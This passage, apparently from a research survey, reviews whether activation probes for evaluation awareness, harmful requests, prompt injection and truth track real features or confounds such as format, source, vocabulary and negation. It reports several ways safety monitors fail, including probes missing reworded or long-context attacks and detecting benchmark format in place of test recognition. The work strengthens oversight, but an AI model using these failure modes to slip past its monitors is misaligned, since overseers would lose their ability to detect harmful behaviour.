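Both kinds of test score +1 and both kinds of real use score −1, so this formula classifies everything correctly based on source. A linear probe can implement it if the activations encode the three features in separate directions. This is plausible because MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts and a language model's rewrites tend to have a distinctive style.

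The perfect score on casual tests makes source recognition more likely, because a line of dialogue with no visible sign of a test offers little else to recognise. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. This was the study's only test of the paired probe on evaluation prompts from new sources, and Devbunova took the result as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. The result isn't conclusive, because the harmful requests imitate those of real users and a model might reasonably treat them as real. A fairer check would hold out a whole source, for instance by training with MuTual and testing on conversational test prompts from another benchmark.

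### Regressing out the source

Researchers sometimes try to subtract the shortcut from the activations instead of collecting conflict cases. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* to examine whether a language model has distinct internal states for deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow from premises), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (choosing the best explanation).

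Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 250 deductive problems from LogiQA 2.0, 250 inductive problems from ARC-Challenge and 250 abductive problems from αNLI. At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out examples. They then fitted a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to predict each activation from the problem's dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained a new probe on the residuals. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation between the reasoning types.

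This doesn't follow, because the dataset and the label were completely aliased. Regressing the activations on the dataset was therefore equivalent to regressing them on the label. Apart from a slight shrinkage due to the penalty, the regression predicts the average activation of each class, so subtracting its prediction leaves all three classes with an average close to zero.

A linear probe can't learn anything from such residuals. Write r_i for the residual of example i, and let y_ik be 1 if the example belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. With all weights at zero, the probe gives each class a probability of 1/3, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights for class k is

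Σ_i (1/3 − y_ik) r_i

The residuals sum to zero within each class, so this gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex, a point with zero gradient is a minimum, and the best probe therefore ignores the activations and guesses. The outcome would have been the same even if Qwen3-14B had three perfectly distinct states for the three types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may have removed genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the option count and response length as a less drastic check, but did not run it.

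The researchers' other results do not establish the cause. Problems in αNLI, the abductive dataset, have two answer options and the others have four, so the option count identifies abductive problems perfectly. A classifier that used only this count and guessed between the other two types would be 67% accurate, but the researchers report only 33.3%. When they restricted the data to LogiQA 2.0 and ARC-Challenge, which both have four options, the probe remained nearly perfect. It must have used another difference between them, which could be vocabulary, topic or the type of reasoning.

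Sahoo and colleagues also looked for differences in how the model reasons. They compared its written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, slightly more than chance. Pushing the activations from one type towards another corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, but the test used at most 15 problems. These results give some support to the view that the model reasons in much the same way throughout, but they are too coarse to establish it.

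The same difficulty arises in a milder form when the confound and the label are correlated but not identical. Suppose that the label y and the confound c each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and that their correlation is ρ. Ignoring noise, let the activation be y·d_y + c·d_c, where d_y and d_c are the directions that encode them. The best linear prediction of y from c is ρc. Regressing the activation on c and subtracting the prediction therefore leaves

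(y − ρc)·d_y

Regressing out the confound removes its direction d_c, but also removes part of the label's signal. The variance of y − ρc is 1 − ρ², compared with 1 for y. At a correlation of 0.8, 36% of the variance along d_y remains. About 10% remains at 0.95, and none at 1. A drop in accuracy after regression is therefore hard to interpret unless the dataset contains enough conflict cases to show how much of the label's signal should have survived.

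High accuracy after regression is also ambiguous, because regression removes only what the researcher has measured. Nguyen and colleagues could have regressed prompt length and special characters out of their activations without removing the effect of the SAD prompts' vocabulary.

### Evaluation awareness under stricter controls

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, showed that vocabulary alone can distinguish the testing prompts in SAD from the deployment prompts. A classifier trained on the counts of 725 words, without a language model's activations, separated held-out prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The testing prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions about models, full of words such as "choices" and "would", while the deployment prompts are real requests with words such as "write" and "message". Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595, close to the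 figure that Nguyen and colleagues had found reassuring.

The word classifier's higher score shows that any direction sensitive to multiple-choice wording can do well on this test set. It does not prove that the probes rely on vocabulary, because the classifier had seen SAD labels in training and the probes had not. To test how well a meaningless direction does, Noël randomly swapped the "yes" and "no" answers within Manek's released contrast pairs, using four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats. This destroys the meaning of the resulting direction but keeps the rest of the method, including the choice of the best layer. Measured by distance from an AUROC of 0.5, the meaningless directions achieved between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, they beat the published score in both formats. Nguyen and colleagues' random directions had looked much weaker, at 0.517, but those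 came from a single layer and so did not benefit from picking the best of 80.

Noël also examined the claim about model size by writing six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, combining them into 36 pairs, and wrapping each pair around identical tasks. Across the four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a probe's score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, with 21 pairs positive and 15 negative. Four models are few for a correlation, but the slopes were largely reproducible when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the test prompts, and both signs also appeared in two other model families. Directions built from the same pair of descriptions but different tasks were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), whereas directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. The results of a study that uses one wording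 therefore depend on that wording as well as on the model.

Chaudhary and colleagues' trend held up better than this suggests. Larger models often have more layers, so their best layer is more likely to score well by luck. When Noël subtracted an estimate of this advantage, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. He lacked the data to repeat the test with meaningless directions on those 15 models, so it remains unclear what grows with size.

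Nayan and colleagues argue that a genuine representation of evaluation persists when the prompt format changes. They trained a logistic regression on the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct for the original SAD prompts and tested it on altered versions of held-out prompts. The model's own accuracy at telling testing from deployment fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.98. But each alteration added the same passage to every prompt, such as a request for output in a particular format or a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing, and left the original text in place. The two classes therefore still differed in vocabulary, and a probe that responds to those words should also perform well on the altered prompts.

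Nayan and colleagues' results on Devbunova's crossed data are more informative, because format predicts the label in SAD but not in the crossed data. They used Nguyen and colleagues' method to build probes from contrast pairs, and applied the probes to ten Gemma models. At the best layers, the probes had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75, higher than those of most models' own answers. The probes could be detecting evaluation awareness and not just format. They could also be detecting the source of each prompt, since each source in the crossed data still has only one label. Selecting the best layers could also have raised the scores. Averaged over all layers, the AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.60.

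Heidari and colleagues removed the format difference from the training data instead. In each of their 16 contrast pairs, one copy contains "You are talking to a real user" and the other contains "You are talking to an AI evaluator." The resulting probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer in all six models they tested. But they tested it on real chat messages from one dataset and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so format and source still predicted the label in the test data. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5.

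The probe's score was also a poor predictor of whether a model would mention being tested. Across models and layers, the rank correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models its peak was no higher than for random directions. Such mentions were rare, which limits what a correlation can show. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side of the probe's direction made models mention tests more often, raising the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model says about evaluation, but a benchmark question may move activations along it because of the question's format rather than because the model has recognised a test.

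## Probes for harmful requests that respond to wording

Devbunova's standard probe learned prompt format because its examples of tests all came from benchmarks and its examples of ordinary use all came from chats. Developers of probes for harmful requests often build their training data the same way, taking harmful requests from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from collections of everyday instructions. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on such data and concluded that the probes detect phrasing and trigger words, not harmfulness. Later studies support part of this conclusion but trace much of the problem to the choice of training data.

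### Near-perfect accuracy until the dataset changes

Wang and colleagues studied seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from seven benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench. They took harmless ones from Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions, and from two sets of factual questions. They used at most 500 prompts per dataset. The probe was a support vector machine that took as input the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token.

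Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca plus one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. The table shows the range of accuracies across the seven models.

| Test data | Correct label | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
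|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | both | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly | harmless | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench | harmful | 10.5–30.5% | 0–7.5% |
| AdvBench | harmful | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

The 0% belongs to Gemma-3-27B, whose probe missed every harmful request in HarmBench.

Grammar may explain part of this. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions and Alpaca mostly of commands, so the training data closely resemble the invented example of the forum and the writing assistant. AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands, so a probe that had learned to detect questions would classify them as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't account for the whole result, because Dolly contains many questions and the probes flagged few of them.

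Moving the probe to another layer did not help. In three of the models, probes were already 94–98% accurate in distribution on the first layer, where the network has barely begun to process the text. Telling these datasets apart evidently takes very little understanding of them. On AdvBench, the probes caught only 23–46% of the harmful requests, whether they used the first, middle or last layer.

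### Word counts, rewritten requests and alarming questions

Wang and colleagues ran three follow-up experiments to find out what the probes had learned. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which rely only on the frequency of words and short word sequences in a prompt. These classifiers were 84–100% accurate on the in-distribution tests, mostly above 95%. The probes' high scores are therefore not evidence that they learned anything deeper than vocabulary. As with Noël's word classifier, though, similar scores don't show that the probes relied on vocabulary.

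In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to replace the harmful terms in the harmful requests with harmless ones while preserving grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then tested probes trained on the original requests on these "cleaned" versions.

The cleaned requests are harmless rewrites, so a good harm detector would score near 100% on them. For Gemma-3-4B, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca scored 24.4%, which means it flagged 75.6% of them as harmful. Across all models and datasets in this experiment, the probes flagged 63–92%. The results are easy to misread, partly because one table caption in the paper describes accuracy on the cleaned requests as high when the table shows it falling sharply.

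GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned, harmless requests, and the probes' accuracy recovered to 82.7–100%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes depended on "instructional patterns", the typical phrasing of the harmful requests.

An experiment needs four kinds of request to separate content from phrasing, but this one had three. The table shows the share of each kind that the probes flagged after training on Alpaca and either AdvBench or HarmBench.

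| Content | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | nearly all | not tested |
| Harmless | 64–79% | 0–17% |

The recovery is hard to interpret because the probes were not tested on paraphrases of the original harmful requests, which would have settled the question. The probes had already classified most harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets as harmless, so they might do the same with anything GPT-4o paraphrases. The paraphrases may also resemble Alpaca, whose instructions were written by an earlier OpenAI model.

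The false alarms on the cleaned requests are better evidence that phrasing matters, though the rewrites also have peculiarities. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, and one example in their instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The probes also flagged fewer rewrites than originals, so the change of content had some effect.

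The last experiment tested trigger words using XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The probes flagged 40–80% of these prompts, a serious rate of false alarms. The words may not be the only cause, because most XSTest prompts are also short questions and the experiment didn't include similar questions with neutral words for comparison. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, where both classes consist mostly of commands. These probes flagged at most 3 of the same 250 prompts. They differed in other respects too, but the result shows that alarming words alone don't set off every harm probe.

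### A wrong direction or a shifted threshold

A probe can miss harmful requests in an unfamiliar dataset because the probe's direction is wrong, so harmful requests no longer score above harmless ones. It can also miss them because all the new prompts score lower than the training prompts, even though harmful requests still score above harmless ones. Choosing a new threshold fixes the second problem but not the first.

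Wang and colleagues' accuracies can't distinguish the two, because each unfamiliar dataset contains only one class. Let TPR be the share of harmful requests that the probe flags and FPR the share of harmless ones. If the probe flags the harmful member of a pair and not the harmless one, it has certainly ranked them correctly. If it flags only the harmless member, it has certainly ranked them wrongly. All other pairs could go either way, so

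TPR(1 − FPR) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − FPR(1 − TPR)

The Gemma-3-27B probe flagged none of the requests in HarmBench but 10.2% of those in Dolly. Given these rates, its AUROC on the two datasets could be anywhere from 0 to 0.898.

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, however, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench requests. A probe that ranks prompts well should flag a larger share of the harmful ones at any threshold, so this suggests that the ranking was also wrong, at least among the highest-scoring prompts.

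Schwarz's main test used 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking for something harmful and the other for help with legitimate work. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. Difference-in-means probes on five models ranked AdvBench and XSTest prompts with AUROCs of 0.996–0.999, but ranked the paired requests with AUROCs of only 0.701–0.860. With thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts, the probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones.

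The probe on Llama 3.1 8B had both faults. It gave the harmful request the higher score in 58 of the 70 pairs, so its scores contained some information about what the user wanted. But it flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. With a new threshold chosen on other pairs, the error rate still averaged 33% across the two classes, because the harmful request in one pair often scored below the harmless request in another. Topic seems to affect the score more than the requested action does.

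Logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear probe, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, had the opposite problem and missed many harmful requests. They caught only 20–67% of the harmful requests and flagged at most 21% of the harmless ones.

### Whether the models recognise harm

When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of their models whether prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly were malicious, the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time. The models could therefore recognise harmful requests that the probes had missed.

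This test has its own weakness, since none of the four datasets was designed to include conflict cases. A model that reacted only to alarming words might also do well on these datasets, and models sometimes react this way. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, report that Qwen3-8B refused to give a plan to "assassinate procrastination" and then offered one for overcoming procrastination.

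Asking a model whether a request is harmful also changes its activations. The model may work this out only when asked, in which case the activations on the request alone would contain less for a probe to detect. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) applied this idea by appending a short classification question to each request and reading the activation at the end of the question. This improved detection on benchmarks absent from training. Even a question with meaningless placeholder categories improved the probe's ranking of harmful requests above benign ones. Naming the real categories, malicious and benign, helped the probe catch more harmful requests at low false-alarm rates.

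### Harmless training examples that sound harmful

If the training data caused much of the probes' reliance on wording, adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, called hard negatives, should reduce it. XSTest can supply these, along with 200 harmful requests that use the same alarming words.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest and tested them on types of prompt absent from training. For example, a probe tested on prompts containing words with a double meaning, such as "kill", was trained without any such prompts. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878–0.931 on four models, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. The probes had evidently learned something that word and character counts do not capture.

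Much of this advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, another benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. The probes' AUROCs fell to 0.669–0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of these harmless requests but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful requests caught only 19–34% of those in OR-Bench. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of these errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

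Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, obtained a much higher AUROC on XSTest, 0.997, for Qwen2.5-7B. They used ordinary cross-validation, which can put prompts of the same type in both the training and the test data, and this may account for some of the difference from Tsatsos's results. Their main finding is that translating prompts into Amharic lowered the AUROC much more on XSTest than on AdvBench and Alpaca. A probe trained on English AdvBench and Alpaca prompts still had an AUROC of 0.977 on the Amharic translations. With XSTest for both training and testing, the AUROC was only 0.561 in Amharic, although it was 0.993 in French. Poor translation could explain some of the drop by blurring the difference between killing a process and killing a person. But the AUROC fell far more in Telugu than in Vietnamese and Arabic, which had similar translation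 quality, so translation is unlikely to be the only cause.

Schwarz also trained probes on the matched pairs. On three models, their AUROC on held-out pairs was 0.980–0.995, and probes trained on the 70 pairs reached 0.930–0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore contain the distinction that the AdvBench and Alpaca probes missed. Much of that distinction is also present in the wording. Text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs reached 0.865–0.955, although those trained on AdvBench and Alpaca were close to chance on the 70 pairs. Hard negatives can remove one set of verbal cues and leave others, especially when language models write both halves of each pair.

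False alarms can also shift from one kind of harmless request to another. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on 15 models with up to 2,000 examples per class, including alarming but harmless requests. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged as many of these alarming but harmless requests as the model refused. At this setting, the share of harmful requests the probe caught was 47 percentage points higher than the share the model refused. But the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreak attempts, while the models refused only 4% of them.

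On all the reworded requests together, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.809. A word-count classifier reached 0.75, and a logistic regression reached 0.794 using sentence embeddings computed from the text by a separate small model. The probe's clearest advantage was on harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's.

These probes used the activation at the end of the user's request. Probes that used the activation just before the reply could catch more harmful requests, but the ones that did tracked whether each model would refuse. Refusal is another correlate of harm, so a probe that tracks it is of little use for detecting harmful requests that the model answers.

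Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured the benefit of matched training data while keeping everything else the same. They studied the related task of detecting instructions that an outsider has planted in text an AI agent reads. They added the same conversations without the planted text to the training data, along with harmless notices that had the same formatting. In applications that the probes had seen in training, false alarms fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on the clean conversations and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the harmless notices. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probes flagged only 58% of attacks in plain text at the default threshold, compared with 95% for probes trained in the standard way.

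Another option is to train probes on data from more sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts by leaving out one dataset at a time and training on the rest. Probes on activations reached an AUROC of 0.912 on the held-out datasets. This is well below the near-perfect scores of in-distribution tests, but the drop is much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues saw after training on a single harmful dataset.

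### The probes built for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues had more control over the data for their cyberattack probes, which they trained on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts collected and labelled short attack requests and hard negatives, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. The training data also included ordinary user traffic and a few multi-turn conversations, but no long inputs.

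Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data. Because attacks are rare, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on hard negatives. The table shows error rates on the test data. "Prompted" means the model received the text with an instruction to classify it.

| Classifier | Short hard negatives flagged | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
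|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 11.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Linear, peak of a moving average | 16.8% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 10.1% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 7.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| Rolling attention | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 5.4% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 6.6% | 32.1% |
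| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 14.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

The ordinary linear probe missed 99.1% of attacks in long inputs because it averages its score over all tokens, and these inputs were mostly harmless code. In an input of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens has only 1/9,000 of the influence on the average that it would have alone. With the same weights but the peak of a moving average as its score, the probe missed only 1.7%, so its direction was not the problem. However, a longer text has more chances to produce a high peak, and this version flagged 13.6% of ordinary long inputs and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

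Two designs worked on long inputs despite being trained only on shorter ones. The rolling attention probe passes each token's activation through a small neural network to get a score, takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window using learned weights, and outputs the highest average. The other design came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly revises a program and keeps the versions that score best. An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs worked about as well, but training it was 22 times as expensive.

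The rolling attention probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, and the training data contained only 41 examples. The percentages for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that test set was probably small, and differences of a few points mean little. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten to disguise them, while prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

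Even the simplest linear probe flagged only 11.4% of the short hard negatives while catching 86% of short attacks. Wang and colleagues' probes, by comparison, flagged 40–80% of XSTest prompts. A linear probe can thus perform well despite alarming vocabulary in at least one specialised domain. The better training data may be the reason, but Kramár and colleagues did not train a version without hard negatives. The same experts also curated the short security requests for both training and testing, so the probe might raise more false alarms on harmless security questions curated by another team.

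Kramár and colleagues recommend using a language model for cases where a probe is uncertain. When the rolling attention probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide.

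## Topic, sentiment and negation in probes for truth

Probes for truth have failed in much the same way as probes for harm, but they are easier to test. Adding "not" to a factual statement reverses its truth value but leaves its topic and nearly all its words unchanged. In 2023, this test exposed a weakness in probes that had worked well on unfamiliar topics.

### Training on true and false statements

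Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they took a true statement from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false one by swapping in the value from another row. They ran each statement through a language model, recorded the activation at the last word and trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, to predict whether the statement was true.

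Topic would be a shortcut if, for example, most statements about cities were true and most about animals were false. Azaria and Mitchell prevented this by keeping true and false statements roughly balanced within each topic. A classifier might still learn patterns that work only within one topic, so Azaria and Mitchell trained theirs on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. The same classifier reached 54% when trained on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older model. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reproduced the overall pattern on OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B.

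Nearly all the statements in the six topics were affirmative, and most were true exactly when the subject and the attribute belonged together. True statements also tend to be more probable as text, more widely believed and more likely to get agreement when put to the model. A classifier that detected any of these properties instead of truth could pass the test on a held-out topic.

Azaria and Mitchell examined text probability. OPT-6.7B assigned "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the sentence is shorter, but their classifier scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62. The classifier did less well on 245 statements written by OPT-6.7B. It labeled about 70% of them true, although only 49% were, and Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it labeled anything plausible as true. Their examples included two sentences with a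 negation, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, so a classifier that treated negation as a sign of falsehood would have classified them correctly.

### The negation test

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these classifiers on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy at three layers.

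| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Other topics, affirmative | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | Other topics, affirmative | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | All topics, affirmative, plus negated companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Other topics, affirmative | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | Other topics, affirmative | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
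| Negated companies | All topics, affirmative, plus negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

When classifiers were trained on affirmative statements from other topics, five of the six results on negated statements were below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new classifiers on the affirmative version of every test statement, along with negated statements from the other topic. Accuracy rose to only 53–63%. They concluded that the classifiers had learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training data rather than truth itself.

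A classifier that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same label as its affirmative version, so its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%. A classifier that labeled every negated statement false would get about 50%. The actual accuracies of 37–41% lie between the two, so neither shortcut alone explains them.

### Likely text and close association

A language model is trained to predict text, so its activations carry information about which continuations are likely. After "The city of Paris is in", the word "France" is both likely and true. After "The city of Paris is not in", "France" is still the most likely country, but it makes the sentence false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements placing cities in countries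 and −0.63 for their negations. For statements translating Spanish words, it was 0.95, and for their negations −0.89. Negated statements can therefore also serve as conflict cases for text likelihood.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes to detect likelihood alone, using 10,000 nonfactual passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one. These probes were accurate on the Spanish translations, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better. On LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations with each of three training methods.

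Vocabulary does not explain this kind of transfer either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on word sequences from the statements about cities and their negations, and tested it on negated translations. The classifier's accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for the original probes on the two larger models.

When Marks and Tegmark pushed the activations of LLaMA-2-13B along the direction of a likelihood probe, the model's true-or-false verdicts moved 54–70% of the way to the opposite answer. They tested only affirmative translations, where truth and likelihood almost coincide, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses truth or likelihood.

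*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes, trained in the same way, may track coherence or likelihood. But it found that the direction separating falsehoods that people of a past era believed from other falsehoods is nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This makes it less likely that the truth probe simply detects claims that somebody once believed.

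Marks and Tegmark proposed another candidate for the shortcut, which they called close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not a sentence contains "not". In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the corresponding direction for their negations. The two directions became roughly perpendicular in subsequent layers and aligned in still later ones.

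### A truth direction that reverses under negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In their model, the activation is approximately

h = μ + y·t_G + yq·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that kind, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is what Bürger and colleagues call a polarity-sensitive direction, whose relation to truth reverses under negation. The presence of "not" by itself shifts true and false statements equally, so that shift is part of μ, not t_P.

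| Statement | Truth (y) | Polarity (q) | Product (yq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The columns for y and yq are identical in the two affirmative rows. This is perfect aliasing again, so a probe trained on such statements can't separate t_G from t_P. The difference in means is 2(t_G + t_P). The product yq is +1 whenever the sentence names Paris with France, so t_P behaves like Marks and Tegmark's close association.

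For negated statements, the difference between the true and false means is 2(t_G − t_P). A probe along t_G + t_P ranks true negated statements above false ones if t_G is longer than t_P, and below them if t_P is longer. As in the experiments with 37 features, the longer of the two aliased vectors determines the ranking. If the training data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, t_P cancels and the difference in means is 2t_G. Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier trained on both polarities distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

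Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G only about 10%, so this reversal follows from Bürger and colleagues' model. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers t_G became dominant, and the probe transferred well to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth in language models.

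How well a truth probe handles negation also depends on the model's training. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes trained on simple statements to negated ones, and measured the gap between true and false statements in standard deviations. In the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the gap had the wrong sign (−1.28 and −1.43). After supervised fine-tuning, it was +0.69 and +3.05. Fine-tuning also improved the models' answers to questions about negated statements, which had been poor. The study did not test whether individual answers followed the probe's direction.

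Balancing affirmative and negated statements removes only this ambiguity. A reader of Bürger's summary suggested that t_G might combine several features, one of which could reverse in, for example, French text. Bürger agreed this was possible but pointed out that t_G had transferred to new topics, statement types and punctuation.

### Sentiment

Sentiment, like close association, could be confounded with truth in a probe's training data. Suppose a developer trains a probe on health claims, where most of the true claims are good news ("Vaccines prevent measles") and most of the false ones are bad news ("Tap water causes blindness"). Conflict cases would include true bad news ("Smoking causes lung cancer") and false good news ("Honey cures diabetes"). The evidence that real truth probes follow sentiment is indirect, because it comes from experiments on related judgements, not from conflict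 cases like these.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction in which its activations varied most. At layer 28, this judgement axis explained 26.3% of the variance. When the model judged whether words were positive or negative, its activations' positions on this axis correlated at 0.964 with their positions on an axis derived from the word task. For true and false statements about alphabetical order, the corresponding correlation with a truth axis was 0.995.

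Pushing activations along the judgement axis made the model favour positive or negative words but had no significant effect on its choice between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". It also changed the model's answers to factual questions. One such answer was that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary because "i" comes before "h".

These results show that one direction can influence judgements of both value and fact. But in every task the model was about to give a favourable or unfavourable verdict, so the axis may represent the upcoming verdict rather than sentiment. Lu and colleagues partly accept this reading, since they named the axis the Valence-Assent Axis. The correlation of 0.995 is also less remarkable than it looks, because if true and false statements form two tight clusters, positions on any two axes that separate the clusters will be highly correlated, even if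 the axes point in quite different directions.

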